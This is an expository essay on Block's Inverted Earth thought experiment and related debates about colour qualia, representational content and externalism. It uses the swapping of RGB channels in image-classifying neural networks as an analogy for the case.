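# Inverted Earth and swapped colour channels in machine perception

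## What are colour qualities, and what can be swapped?

Inverted Earth is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind about what makes a colour look the way it does. A traveller from Earth visits a planet where everything has the opposite colour to its counterpart on Earth. Lenses in her eyes turn the colours back, so nothing changes inside her. Block (1990), in *Inverted Earth*, used the case to challenge the computational approach to the mind, which holds that two people with the same computational make-up cannot differ in how things look to them. Bartlett's *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth* traces the case to Gilbert Harman, who introduced it in 1982 to support a view that Block attacked.

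A programmer can create a similar case with a vision network, a computer program that learns to sort pictures, by swapping the red, green and blue numbers in every picture and then inspecting what happens inside the network. Before comparing the traveller with the network, it helps to know what a colour quality is and what is swapped in each case.

### Qualities and contents

Alex Byrne, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, starts with someone who sees vermilion, crimson and turquoise patches one after another in good light. For a person with normal colour vision, what it is like to see the crimson patch is closer to what it is like to see the vermilion one than the turquoise one. The quality, or "quale" (plural "qualia"), of a colour experience is what the experience is like for the one who has it. The crimson experience has a narrow quality that the other two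 lack, and a broader reddish quality that it shares with experiences of vermilion, fire trucks and ripe tomatoes.

In this sense a quality belongs to the experience, not to the tomato. Philosophers use the word "qualia" in different ways. Fred Dretske applied it to the colours of objects, while Daniel Dennett defined qualia as ineffable and private and then rejected the whole idea. Byrne thinks much of the resulting disagreement is about words. His own definition leaves open whether qualities are physical, and it uses colour words only to pick qualities out. "The quality people have when they look at ripe tomatoes" picks out a quality in roughly the way that "the last man to walk on the moon" picks out Eugene Cernan, who would have been the same man if he had stayed on Earth. So it makes sense to ask whether the same quality could have gone with a different colour.

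An experience also has content, which is the way it represents the world as being, for example that the surface ahead is red. Ross explains in *Spectrum Inversion* that the distinguishing feature of content is that it can be accurate or inaccurate. If a white shirt looks pink under a red stage lamp, the content "that shirt is pink" is wrong, but the quality of the experience is neither right nor wrong. Ross calls these the "colour-representing" and "colour-feeling" aspects of one experience.

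An experience's quality and its content usually go together, and many philosophers (representationalists) hold that the quality depends on the content, or simply is the experience's representing red or green. There is a modest reason to doubt this. In a 1968 experiment that Byrne describes, Leo Hurvich and colleagues reported that the light which looks green with no trace of blue or yellow varied among 50 people from a wavelength of 490 to one of 520 nanometres. That is a wide spread, since a light 15 nanometres away from a person's pure green already looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to that person. So when two people with normal sight look at the same patch, their experiences may well differ slightly in quality. Yet both call it green and can find it again the next day, and it seems arbitrary to say that one of them misperceives it. If neither does, their experiences share a content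 and differ in quality. A representationalist can still reasonably reply that one of the two is slightly wrong, or that a patch has its colour only relative to a perceiver, though each reply has drawbacks.

### Position in the hue circle

Hues form a circle. The Natural Colour System (NCS), a commercial scheme for describing colours by how they look, builds its circle from red, yellow, green and blue, the four hues that people can see as pure. A pure yellow, for example, looks neither reddish nor greenish. The International Commission on Illumination (CIE), which keeps the official vocabulary of the subject, similarly defines a *unique hue* as one that cannot be further described by any hue name except its own. Orange is not a unique hue because it is both reddish and yellowish. The four pure hues sit a quarter-turn apart in the order red, yellow, green and blue, so red is opposite green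 and yellow is opposite blue. These are the opponent pairs, and no hue is both reddish and greenish or both yellowish and bluish.

Block calls the colours of his planet "complementary" to Earth's, and his examples (yellow sky, red grass) show that he means opponент colours. Colour scientists use the word differently. The CIE defines *complementary colour stimuli* as two lights that mix to a colourless one. Red and green are opponents, but they aren't complementary in the CIE's sense, because red and green light on a screen mix to yellow.

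Red is one quarter-turn from yellow on the hue circle, one from blue and two from green. A list of all such distances is a very small quality space, a map of what a perceiver can tell apart and how similar things seem to it. The position of a quality is its place in that pattern of distances. Turning the whole circle by half swaps red with green and yellow with blue, but leaves every distance unchanged. Red and yellow were one quarter-turn apart, and so are green and blue, which have taken their places. Each of the four hues has two neighbours and one opposite, so position in this circle doesn't distinguish red from green.

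Human colours also vary in lightness and saturation (vividness), and the resulting colour solid is lopsided. Yellows are most vivid at a higher lightness than reds and blues are. People can distinguish more steps of hue between blue and red than between yellow and green. Yellow becomes brown when darkened, which looks like a different colour, while dark blue still looks blue. Irregularities like these could give each hue a unique position in the solid. The arrangement of hues also depends on the colour system used. The Munsell system, an older rival of the NCS, adds purple to red, yellow, green and blue and spaces the five hues equally. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia*, Byrne warns against assuming that exactly one colour space is the real one.

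### The inverted spectrum

John Locke imagined in 1689 that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's. Both men would call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and neither could ever find out. The modern version has two characters, Nonvert and Invert. Looking at a ripe strawberry, Nonvert has the usual quality. Invert has the one that Nonvert gets from limes, and the exchange runs systematically through all their experiences. They live in the same world and use colour words alike, but their inner states differ. (The name "inverted spectrum" misleads a little, since the light stays as it was and so do the strawberries.)

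If such a pair could exist, several theories would face a serious problem. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects, and Invert's states may have the same causes and effects as Nonvert's. Representationalists explain the quality of an experience by what it represents, and both characters seem to see, correctly, that the strawberry is red. However, a simple half-turn of ordinary human colour space would probably be detectable. Invert would judge the most vivid shades of what she calls "blue" to be lighter than the most vivid shades of what she calls "yellow", and she would fail to separate some bluish reds that Nonvert can tell apart. Sydney Shoemaker answered such objections by pointing to simpler perceivers, who see only black, white and greys and could have those exchanged. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon reply that no quality space can be symmetrical, so no creature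 could undergo an undetectable inversion.

Block's own version shows a further difficulty about evidence. As Ross retells it, a surgeon inverts one person's colours overnight, so that strawberries now look to her as limes used to look. Over the years she learns to call them red again, at first with effort and later without. Then amnesia removes all memory of how things looked before, and she talks and acts as she did before the operation. Dennett and others doubt that her qualities are still inverted, or that anyone could be confident that they are. Nothing seems wrong to her, and even before the amnesia she might have been misremembering.

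Inverted Earth reverses the set-up. The world has different colours, and the lenses keep the traveller's inner states the same. She doesn't have to relearn colour words or account for odd memories.

### What depends on the surroundings

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its lakes, which tastes like water and quenches thirst, has a different chemical formula, XYZ. In 1750 no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, but when an Earthling of that time said "water" he referred to H2O, and his exact double on Twin Earth referred to XYZ. Other philosophers soon extended the point from words to thoughts. Externalists about content hold that what a mental state represents depends partly on the surroundings of whoever has it, while internalists hold that it depends only on what is inside. The Stanford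 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* compares this to a mosquito bite. A mark on the skin is a mosquito bite only if a mosquito made it, even if a surgeon could make an identical mark. In a 2009 poll of analytic philosophers, 51% accepted or leaned towards externalism, and 20% endorsed internalism.

Three claims about colour experience each have many defenders: its content depends on the surroundings, its quality varies with its content, and its quality depends only on what is inside the perceiver. Byrne shows that they cannot all be true, using the example of two perfect duplicates in differently coloured worlds. If content depends on the surroundings, one twin's experience can represent red while the other's represents green. If quality varies with content, their qualities differ too. But the twins are the same inside, so if quality depends only on what is inside,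 their qualities should be the same.

These claims cannot all be true, and philosophers have rejected each of them. Dretske denied that quality depends only on what is inside the perceiver. On his tracking theory, the outside colour that a state responds to, or has the function of indicating, fixes both the state's content and its quality. Block holds that quality and content can diverge, and David Chalmers denies that the relevant content depends on the surroundings. Position theorists, who hold that a quality is defined by its place among the others, also explain quality by what is inside the perceiver, but they appeal to a pattern rather than any single state.

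### Pixels, weights and activations

A typical digital camera has a grid of light sensors behind tiny red, green and blue filters. Its software combines their readings to give every pixel, or point of the picture, three numbers, usually from 0 to 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue. A ripe tomato might give (200, 40, 30). Three equal numbers make a grey, with black at (0, 0, 0) and white at (255, 255, 255). A small picture of 224 by 224 pixels is thus a list of 150,528 numbers. The tomato's 200 counts as the red value only because it comes first, by convention. OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library, puts blue first by default, and programmers who forget this end up swapping red and blue.

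A vision network turns such a list into a label through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of many units, and a unit is a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and very often replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation. For a unit with a single pixel as its input, the formula is

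activation = max(0, *w*R × red + *w*G × green + *w*B × blue + constant).

With weights of 0.01, −0.01 and 0 and a constant of 0, the tomato pixel gives 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6. A lime pixel of (40, 200, 30) gives −1.6, which becomes 0. This unit is active for pixels that are more red than green. In a real network, units in the first layer usually take in a patch of several pixels. The activations of each layer are the inputs to the next, and the last layer gives a score for each possible label.

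The weights come from training. A programmer starts with random ones, runs labelled pictures through the network, and uses an algorithm to repeatedly adjust every weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the errors. After that the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with each picture. Anyone who has the network can read both exactly, which no neuroscientist can do for a human brain. They can also measure how far apart the activations for tomatoes, oranges and limes are, and use those distances to map the network's inner states. These measurements don't settle whether the network has any qualities for the map to represent.

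### One tomato, several swaps

A channel permutation reorders the red, green and blue numbers of every pixel in the same way. Three numbers have six possible orders, five of which differ from the original. Exchanging red and green turns the tomato's (200, 40, 30) into (40, 200, 30), a strong green. The philosophers' half-turn of the hue circle exchanges yellow and blue, but no channel permutation can do this, because pure yellow on a screen, (255, 255, 0), has two high numbers and pure blue, (0, 0, 255), has only one. Exchanging red and green leaves both colours unchanged. Every permutation also leaves greys unchanged, which does match Block's planet, where snow is white and coal is black.

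An image file can record a tomato as (40, 200, 30), a green, after either a sensor swap or a recolouring of the world. A sensor swap is a change in the eye or camera that reorders the colour signals while the world stays the same, as when somebody crosses two wires in a camera pointed at a red tomato. In a recoloured world, the sensors are unchanged but objects have exchanged colours, so the tomato itself is green.

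| Tomato | Camera | Pixel |
|---|---|---|
| red | ordinary | (200, 40, 30) |
| red | red and green crossed | (40, 200, 30) |
| green | ordinary | (40, 200, 30) |
| green | red and green crossed | (200, 40, 30) |

A green tomato in front of a crossed camera corresponds to the red-green part of Inverted Earth, with the crossed wires acting as the lenses. A given network will compute the same activations in every layer for this tomato as for a red tomato in front of an ordinary camera, because the input is the same. What happens when a network is trained on permuted pictures is a separate question. The description "permuted channels" therefore leaves out whether the object in front of the camera was red or green, which matters a great deal to a tracking theorist but may not matter to a position theorist.

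The traveller's experience raises the same question. A green tomato on Inverted Earth puts her in the inner state that a red one used to, and that state still has the same relations to all her other states. Is its quality determined by the tomato's colour or by those relations?

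## What happens to the traveller to Inverted Earth?

Every colour on Inverted Earth is reversed, so the sky is yellow and fire hydrants are green, though the daylight is the same as ours. The inhabitants speak a language that sounds exactly like English, but their colour words are swapped too, so "blue" means yellow and "red" means green. A native who calls the yellow sky "blue" is speaking correctly. Block (1995), in *Qualia*, gives the example of someone on Earth who has to fax an order for "blue paint" to get yellow paint from Inverted Earth.

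The traveller is from Earth and, in one of Block's versions, is fifteen years old. Scientists drug her, put colour-inverting lenses in her eyes and carry her to Inverted Earth, where she takes the place of a counterpart whose life matches hers in everything except the colours of things. They also recolour her skin so that she won't be shocked when she wakes and sees her feet through the lenses. In the morning, light from the yellow sky passes through the lenses and affects the rest of her visual system just as light from a blue sky used to. She notices nothing odd, and when she remarks on how blue the sky is, the neighbours agree.

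To keep the traveller from noticing the change, Block assumes that she knows nothing about the science of colour, and he leaves black and white as they are. Byrne's notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggest a reason for leaving them. If black and white objects changed places too, shadows would still be dark and the shine on a pepper would still be white. Lenses that exchanged black and white would therefore make the shadows look pale, which she would easily notice. Block stipulates that the lenses do not disturb her visual system, though it is doubtful that any lenses could leave a real human visual system undisturbed. For readers who suspect that the planet is impossible, he offers an alternative case of two people who grow up in separate rooms with opposite colours.

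When the traveller first says "the sky is blue" on Inverted Earth, her remark is false, even though everybody agrees with it. The sky there is yellow, and she still speaks Earth English, in which "blue" means blue. Block argues that after fifty years there, she means yellow by "blue", as the natives do, so the same remark is true.

Bartlett compares the traveller's experiences before her abduction with her experiences on Inverted Earth after their content has shifted, and names two possible verdicts. SAME is the verdict that her experiences have the colour qualities they had on Earth, and DIFFERENT is the verdict that those qualities have changed. Bartlett points out that neither verdict is part of the story, since one can describe the lenses, the planet and the fifty years without mentioning the qualities of her experiences. Block reaches SAME as a conclusion, but the philosopher Michael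 Tye wrote as if the example simply assumed that things still look as they used to.

### Harman's verdict

Harman drew the other conclusion from almost the same story. He was defending a theory on which a concept gets its meaning from its functional role in perception, reasoning and the decisions that lead to action. In a passage from *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, he counts relations to things in the outside world, including past and future ones, as part of that role.

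In Harman's 1982 version, the sky of Inverted Earth is orange, and the person who lives there has adapted perfectly to her lenses. When she looks up, her experience has the same physical basis as a normal Earthling's experience of a blue sky. Harman nevertheless holds that the sky looks orange to her and blue to the Earthling. He attributes the difference to an experience's "functional characteristics within an assumed normal context" (quoted in Bartlett), not to its intrinsic character or physical basis.

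A thermometer offers a rough analogy. A needle pointing to 30 means a warm day on a Celsius thermometer and freezing weather on a Fahrenheit one. Nobody could tell which by studying the needle alone, because that depends on what weather normally puts it there. Similarly, orange things normally put Harman's traveller into the state that blue things produce in Earthlings, and she uses that state to recognise orange things and think about them.

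Putnam's Twin Earth has no counterpart to the lenses, and Bartlett explains why Harman needed them. Suppose the traveller woke up and exclaimed that all the colours had reversed. Something in her body must have changed to make her say so, and a philosopher who thinks that qualities depend only on what is inside the body could use that change to explain why things look different to her. The lenses prevent any such change, so if the sky looks different to her anyway, her surroundings must be responsible.

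Harman and Block reach opposite verdicts, but both hold that after a long enough stay the traveller's experience represents the sky as having its local colour. According to Byrne's notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Block even accepts a functional account of that content, and for this reason calls his own position "quasi-functional". So if "the sky looks yellow to her" is a statement about what her experience represents, Block can accept it. They disagree about whether the experience has a quality beyond this content. Harman thinks it doesn't, so for him a change of content is already a change of quality. Block thinks the content can change while the quality stays the same.

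### Block's argument

Block argues against a functionalist theory of quality, and he distinguishes two kinds of functional role. A *long-arm* role includes things in the outside world among the causes and effects of a mental state. The long-arm role of the reddish quality would be, roughly, that red things cause it in suitable circumstances and that its owner uses it to think about red things and act on them. A *short-arm* role includes only sensory input, internal processes and the resulting bodily movements.

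The "bluish quality" here is the one the traveller got from the sky on Earth, and the "yellowish quality" is the one she got from bananas there.

1. The lenses cancel the change in the colours of objects. Whenever the traveller looks at the yellow sky, she is in the same inner states as when she looked at the blue one on Earth.
2. A person who is in the same inner states has the same colour qualities.
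3. So after fifty years the sky still gives her the bluish quality, and SAME is correct.
4. By then, however, her experience represents the sky as yellow, as a native's does.
5. Its long-arm role has changed in the same way. Yellow things now cause the experience, and she uses it to think about yellow things and to find them.
6. So the quality has stayed as it was while the content and the long-arm role have changed. It cannot be identical with either of them.

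Block supports the second step in two ways. One is the general principle that qualities cannot differ unless brains do. He illustrates it by replacing the traveller with identical twins, one of whom gets inverting lenses at birth and grows up on Inverted Earth. When each twin looks at the sky over his own planet, their brains are molecular duplicates and both exclaim "How blue!" Yet if asked to match the sky to colour chips made on Earth, the twin on Earth will choose a blue chip and the other a yellow one. The principle implies that the twins have the same qualities despite choosing different chips. The principle is plausible, but Harman denies it, so appealing to it can't do much to persuade him.

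Block's other argument relies on what the traveller notices rather than on her brain. She wakes up in her counterpart's bed and notices no difference, which is a good reason to think that there is none. But this covers only the first morning, when the content of her experiences has not shifted yet. A tracking theorist who expects the qualities of her experiences to change eventually can agree that they haven't changed yet. Block needs them to stay the same over the following decades too. The traveller never notices a change in those years either, but people are poor at noticing some kinds of change.

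Macpherson (2005), in *Colour Inversion Problems for Representationalism*, considers this worry. In one experiment, subjects counted the passes in a film of a basketball game, and about half of them failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk across the court. In others, people missed an object's slow change of colour. Macpherson replies that these failures occur under special conditions, such as distraction, and that otherwise we should normally assume that a person who notices no change in her experience has had none. She also finds it hard to imagine that anybody could miss a change in the colour of everything in view, though she knew of no experiment that had tested this. Her assumption seems a fair default, but a shift spread over many years is very different from anything in the experiments. Noticing one would also depend on the traveller's memory of how things used to look, which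 Tye argues would shift as well.

Bartlett judges, without citing a survey, that few philosophers find DIFFERENT plausible on its face. Even Tyler Burge, one of the founders of externalism about thoughts, finds it hard to believe that an experience's quality is a matter of what it represents. Bartlett points out that many people find it natural to argue that a woman's experiences must have the same quality because she has noticed no difference in them, though nobody is much inclined to argue that a man's thoughts on Twin Earth must still be about H2O because he hasn't noticed that the lakes contain XYZ.

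### Why the content would shift

The claim that her content changes rests on an analogy that Block got from the philosopher Martin Davies. Suppose the traveller could recognise Margaret Thatcher before the journey. Inverted Earth has a twin Thatcher, and when the traveller first sees the twin and thinks "That's Margaret Thatcher", she is mistaken. But as she sees only the twin in the news over the years, her judgement gradually comes to be about the twin and so becomes correct, even if her way of recognising the face has not changed.

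The traveller's colour words and thoughts would also change in meaning, for two reasons that Macpherson separates. First, the colour that normally causes her thoughts about the sky is now yellow. Second, she lives among people who use "blue" for yellow, and she defers to them about what words mean. Byrne adds, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that if she knows where she is and tries to speak the local language, there is little doubt that her "blue" eventually means yellow.

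The analogy works better for her words and judgements than for her experiences. The two Thatchers look alike, and all that changes is which one she is thinking about. To conclude that her visual experience also comes to represent yellow, Block must further assume that experiences get their content from the outside colour that normally causes them. Dretske does not accept this. On his version of tracking theory, the surroundings in which human sight evolved fix the content, so fifty years elsewhere make no difference and he can accept SAME. Tye and the philosopher William Lycan have each defended DIFFERENT, although Tye later joined Dretske.

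### One quality with two contents, one content with two qualities

If Block is right about both the quality and the content, several experiences that usually occur together no longer do. The last row of the table is for a native who wears no lenses and has eyes and a brain like ours.

| Who is looking, and at what | Quality | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller at 15, Earth's sky | bluish | blue |
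| Traveller at 15, a banana on Earth | yellowish | yellow |
| Traveller on arrival, Inverted Earth's sky | bluish | blue (mistaken) |
| Traveller at 65, Inverted Earth's sky | bluish | yellow |
| Native, Inverted Earth's sky | yellowish | yellow |

The traveller's experiences of the sky at fifteen and at sixty-five have the same quality but different contents. People usually encounter the argument in this form, and Macpherson explains that it threatens the strongest kind of representationalism, which identifies an experience's quality with its content. If the two were identical, one couldn't change while the other stayed the same.

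A more cautious representationalist claims only that two experiences with the same content must have the same quality, not that quality and content are identical. Her view allows one quality to go with several contents, so Block needs to reverse the argument and find cases where the content is the same but the quality differs. The traveller's experience of the sky at sixty-five represents yellow, as did her experience of a banana at fifteen, but the sky experience has the bluish quality and the banana experience had the yellowish one. Similarly, the native and the aged traveller can look at the same sky and both see correctly that it is yellow, while their experiences differ in quality.

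Besides SAME and the shift of content, the reversed argument assumes only that the sky and bananas looked different to the traveller when she was a girl on Earth.

The case also provides a direct counterexample to the long-arm theory. When the traveller looks at red grass after fifty years, a red thing causes her experience, and she uses the experience to think about red things. According to the long-arm theory, that is enough for the reddish quality. But grass gives her the greenish quality, as it always has. Byrne, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is unsure how much this proves, because Block describes the theory only in outline and a more developed version might assign the traveller a different role. Block does not insist that the case is possible for actual humans. He says it would be enough if other people very like us could go through it, since a functionalist would hardly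 want to say that our experiences are functional states and theirs are not. Byrne replies that once we allow possibilities as remote as this, critics of functionalism can use simpler ones, such as a being that functions exactly as we do but has no experiences.

### Why Block preferred it to the inverted spectrum

Block meant Inverted Earth to improve on the inverted spectrum argument, whose difficulties he sets out himself. Suppose that red things produce one pattern of activity in your visual cortex and another in mine, and that green things do the reverse. A defender of the inverted spectrum would conclude that your colour qualities and mine are swapped. A functionalist can reply that each pattern is only part of what the brain is doing. Taken as a whole, your brain state makes you call a tomato "red" and group it with blood and fire hydrants, and so does mine, so perhaps the two patterns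 are just different ways of having the same experience. Block concedes that the defender has no good answer to this.

The case in which a surgeon inverts one person's colours overnight avoids this problem, because the patient can at least testify that things look different. But critics have attacked every stage of the story. Dennett doubts both the inversion and the adaptation (the relearning of colour words), Georges Rey doubts only the adaptation, and Stephen White doubts the amnesia. Block regards the adaptation as the weakest part, because so many of the patient's responses have to change during it that her qualities might change back too. David Cole argued in 1990 that functionalists should expect this. According to an abstract in *The Inverted Spectrum*, an online collection of notes on the literature, he took experiments with inverted images as evidence that her old qualities would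 return.

None of this affects the traveller to Inverted Earth. She has nothing to relearn or forget, because her words already fit what her neighbours say. It also doesn't matter whether we compare single patterns of activity or whole brains, because both are the same as they were on Earth.

In exchange for these advantages, Block's argument relies more heavily on externalism, because the traveller's mind changes only if her surroundings can change it. A philosopher who thinks that content depends only on what is inside the perceiver will say that neither the content nor the quality of the traveller's experience has changed, and that the story therefore does not separate them.

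### Roles that stop at the skin

A functionalist can also accept SAME without giving up functionalism, by identifying a quality with a short-arm role. The traveller's short-arm roles have not changed, because the same signals reach her brain and lead to the same inner states, and she makes the same movements and sounds. The short-arm theory therefore predicts that her qualities stay the same, as Block holds, so the case gives no reason to reject it. However, these roles must be counted from behind the lenses rather than from the skin, because the lenses are inside her eyes and the light that enters her eyes has changed.

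Harman could not have taken this way out, because he insists that conceptual role must include relations to the world. In the passage from *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, he contrasts himself with writers who treat it as purely internal.

Block also argues against the short-arm theory without relying on Inverted Earth. He asks what difference in internal role could distinguish an experience of red from an experience of green. A natural answer is that they connect with different beliefs, such as the belief that blood is red. But someone could grow up in a room where a computer controls the colour of everything and no object keeps its colour for more than ten seconds. She would have no lasting beliefs about which things are red and which are green, and neither would a person with normal sight who had forgotten every fact about the colours of things. Both would surely still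 have colour experiences, and red would still look different to them from green.

That is a good argument against a short-arm theory that relies on beliefs about blood and grass. But even without such beliefs, the person in the room could see that the wall's current red is closer to the orange of ten seconds ago than to the green before that. A short-arm theory could define her colour qualities by these similarities instead.

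## Can quality depend on the colours outside?

On a short-arm theory, the quality of the traveller's experience depends only on what happens within her body, while tracking theorists hold that it depends on the colours outside. To explain what happens to her experience on Inverted Earth, tracking theorists must also decide which colours count, because the same inner state responded to blue things before the journey and responds to yellow things after it.

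### Two ways to track a colour

In *Color, Externalism, and Switch Cases*, Bain (2007) fits the rival theories into one formula. An inner state represents a colour if, in certain circumstances, the perceiver would be in that state when and only when something of that colour was in view, and because it was in view. The theories differ over which circumstances these are.

In the causal covariation theory, C is whatever circumstances are usual for the perceiver when she is in the state. Let B be the state that Earth's blue sky puts the traveller in. At fifteen she has never worn lenses, so in her usual circumstances blue things produce B. By sixty-five she has worn the lenses for fifty years, and they are part of her usual circumstances. Yellow things produce B through the lenses, so B now represents yellow. If quality follows content, the sky now gives her the yellowish quality instead of the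 bluish one, so causal covariation implies DIFFERENT.

In Dretske's historical theory, C is the set of circumstances in which human colour vision evolved. B helped our ancestors survive by carrying information about blue things, and natural selection preserved it for that reason, so it has the function of indicating blue. Similarly, a fuel gauge still has the function of indicating fuel after a mechanic mistakenly connects it to the water tank. The traveller's journey doesn't change her ancestors' history. When she is sixty-five, B therefore still represents blue and the sky still gives her the bluish quality, so the theory implies SAME. It also implies that her experience has misrepresented the colour of the sky every day for fifty years.

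Tye's later theory takes C to be circumstances that nobody has interfered with, and it counts the lenses as interference.

| Theory | Circumstances that fix the content | B at 15 | B at 65 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal covariation | those now usual for her | blue | yellow | DIFFERENT |
| Dretske's historical theory | those in which human sight evolved | blue | blue | SAME |
| Tye's later theory | those free of interference | blue | blue | SAME |

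The verdicts all assume that quality follows content. Block accepts the contents in the first row and rejects the verdict.

### A reason to look outside the body

Bain argues for externalism about colour experience by imagining a population of humans in an undiscovered part of the Earth. They evolved among the same colours as we did, and they use the same colour words for the same things. But their corneas are a millimetre thicker than ours, and the extra layers happen to match Block's inverting lenses atom for atom. When Len, a member of this population, sees a red cube, he enters the brain state that green things produce in Norm, an ordinary human.

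Suppose the cube looks red to Norm and green to Len. It has only one colour, so at least one of them is wrong. But nothing could determine which one, since both have healthy eyes and can tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones equally well. Bain concludes that the cube looks red to both men. If so, two different brain states represent the same colour, and what they have in common is that red things cause them, one in Norm and the other in Len.

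Abe is an ordinary human who put in inverting lenses a moment ago. When he looks at the cube, his brain is in the same state as Len's, but the cube looks green to him. So the inner state alone can't determine what colour something looks. All three tracking theories give the right answer in this case, which is that Norm and Len see the cube correctly and Abe doesn't.

This is a good argument for anyone who thinks colours are objective properties of things. But someone who thinks redness is a power to produce a certain experience can reply that the cube is red for Norm and green for Len, so neither is wrong. Block can instead grant that the two experiences have the same content and still hold that their qualities differ.

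Bain therefore also has to argue that quality and content cannot vary independently, and he does so by pointing to what Block must accept if they can. Block thinks that qualities may vary a great deal among people with normal sight, while the meaning of "red" surely doesn't. So on Block's view, when people say that a tomato looks red, they are reporting content, and the quality itself "is not expressible in English". Bain finds this hard to reconcile with the idea we started from, that what it is like to see a tomato is familiar and people can notice it and talk about it. The result is certainly odd, though perhaps Block can accept it.

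### Would she remember?

Block's case for SAME rests mainly on what the traveller notices. In a later version of the story, she looks at a clear sky on her last birthday on Earth, and years afterwards at the sky during a birthday party on Inverted Earth. She can't tell the difference, and Block infers that there is no difference in quality.

Tye and Lycan reply that her memories have shifted along with her experiences. At sixty-five she remembers the sky on Earth as "blue", but by then she uses the word to mean yellow, and on the covariation theory her visual memory also represents the old sky as yellow. The memory is false, but it matches how the sky looks to her now, so she can't detect the error by comparing the two.

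Block accepts that the content of the traveller's memories shifts, but not that their quality does. He objects that one can't defend externalism about the quality of experiences by assuming it about the quality of memories, a move he called "a bit pathetic". Lycan replied, "if I have begged the question, I am not alone," since Block was equally assuming that the quality of her memories stays fixed.

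Bain sides with Tye and Lycan, and I think that is right as far as it goes.

Block challenged his opponents to explain how the traveller could be so badly mistaken if her qualities had changed, and a tracking theorist may use his own theory to explain this. Block already holds that she makes one large mistake, since he has to count her statement that the sky looks the colour it always looked as false if she means it as a remark about content. He thinks that people can notice a big, fast change of quality, whereas content can change through the surroundings alone. But a representationalist denies this difference between quality and content. The traveller will say exactly the same things on the covariation theory and on Block's, so what she says doesn't favour either.

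In 1991, Paul Boghossian and David Velleman argued that if the traveller can be so wrong about how tomatoes used to look, she can't even know what colour a tomato looks to her now. Bain replies that she is wrong only about the past, because her judgements about her present experience shift with that experience and so remain true. She can also still tell the look of a tomato from the look of grass when both are in front of her.

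Two further replies are weaker. Lycan suggested that the change might be too gradual to notice, and Tye pointed out that remembering is more like making a sketch than retrieving a photograph, so a traveller's present colour concepts could affect what she recalls. Bartlett answers both by imagining a traveller called Kay, whose visual system has been surgically improved to detect very slow changes. If Kay notices the change and says that tomatoes look different, an internalist can explain the difference in quality by whatever changed in her body to make her say so. The covariation theorist must therefore hold that nobody could notice the change, however sharp their eyes or memory. He can argue that nothing inside Kay changes, so her improved system has nothing to detect. But then the slowness of the change and the sketchiness of memory don't help explain why she fails to notice it.

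### Halfway between blue and yellow

No one in the debate thinks B switches instantly from representing blue to representing yellow. Tye came to see this as a serious problem for causal covariation, because if the traveller's sky looks blue to her in the first year and yellow in the fiftieth, it is unclear how it looks in the twenty-fifth.

A gradual change from blue to yellow normally goes round the hue circle, either through green or through purple, red and orange. But green things have never been the usual cause of B on either planet. If the sky looked green to her for a few years, the quality of her experience would not match anything that B represented, which would contradict the representationalist's own view.

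Perhaps B represents the sky as "blue or yellow" during those years. Tye rejects this because blue and yellow are opposites, and Macpherson can think of no quality that would go with such a content. Bill Brewer proposed instead that the colours fade to black, white and greys when the traveller is least able to tell them apart. But there can be no such time, because her brain works just as it would have on Earth, so she sorts lemons from plums as easily in the twenty-fifth year as in any other.

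Bain thinks the question is unfair. A man who is losing his hair goes through a period when he is neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and nobody asks what third condition he is in during that time. In the same way, "the sky looks blue to her" may be neither clearly true nor clearly false for some years, because it is vague which circumstances are usual for her. The sky need not look a borderline shade to her, such as turquoise.

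A change with no definite date is plausible for content. An Englishman who moves to Chicago will eventually mean the American game by "football", and there need be no particular day on which that happens. It is less plausible for quality. The word "bald" is vague, but a person still has a definite number of hairs, and the sky presumably looks some definite way to the traveller at any given moment. A covariation theorist has to deny this and say that the only definite facts are how long she has worn the lenses and what she has been looking at. The transition did not trouble Lycan, but it led Tye to give up pure covariation.

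A sudden change would avoid the halfway stage but raises other problems. Macpherson imagines a frequent flyer between the two planets who wears her lenses only on Inverted Earth and puts them in and takes them out in grey surroundings, so that she sees no colours reverse. If B represents blue on one planet and yellow on the other, her memories must switch as well, or she would notice that the two skies look different. If the flight is very short and she spends all of it picturing the sky she has just left, the colour of the image must reverse while she is attending to it, without her noticing.

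Her surroundings might instead include both planets, so that B tracks neither colour. B would then represent no colour, and it is hard to say what looking at the sky would be like for her.

Bain answers that the flyer doesn't notice the reversal because her memory of what she was picturing a moment ago has switched too, as has any memory of remembering it. This answer is consistent, but it allows the quality of an image to reverse while a person concentrates on it, without her being able to find out. Tye himself wanted to rule out unnoticeable changes of that kind within a single setting.

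### Who has to prove what?

Bartlett thinks there is no need to ask about the halfway stage, because nobody has given a reason to believe that the traveller's qualities change at all. Harman meant Inverted Earth to do for qualities what Twin Earth does for thoughts. But unlike DIFFERENT, Twin Earth persuades many people before they have accepted any theory. A covariation theorist who defends DIFFERENT by appealing to covariation is using the theory to support the example that was meant to support the theory.

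The memory reply shows at most that the traveller wouldn't notice if the sky came to look yellow, not that it ever does come to look yellow. Bartlett adds that both sides already agree that changes in the body can change the quality of an experience, so anyone who thinks changes in the surroundings can do so too has to argue for it.

He is right about the memory reply, but a theory can have other support. Before relativity, few people would have found it plausible that a moving clock runs slow. Physicists accepted it because it followed from a theory they had other reasons to believe. Bain takes this attitude to Inverted Earth. He thinks we should choose a theory of content on general grounds and use it to decide what happens to the traveller. His argument about Norm and Len provides such grounds, and it is a reason to think that the colours outside matter. However, it supports all three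 tracking theories equally, and two of them imply SAME, so it gives us no reason to think that the traveller's qualities change.

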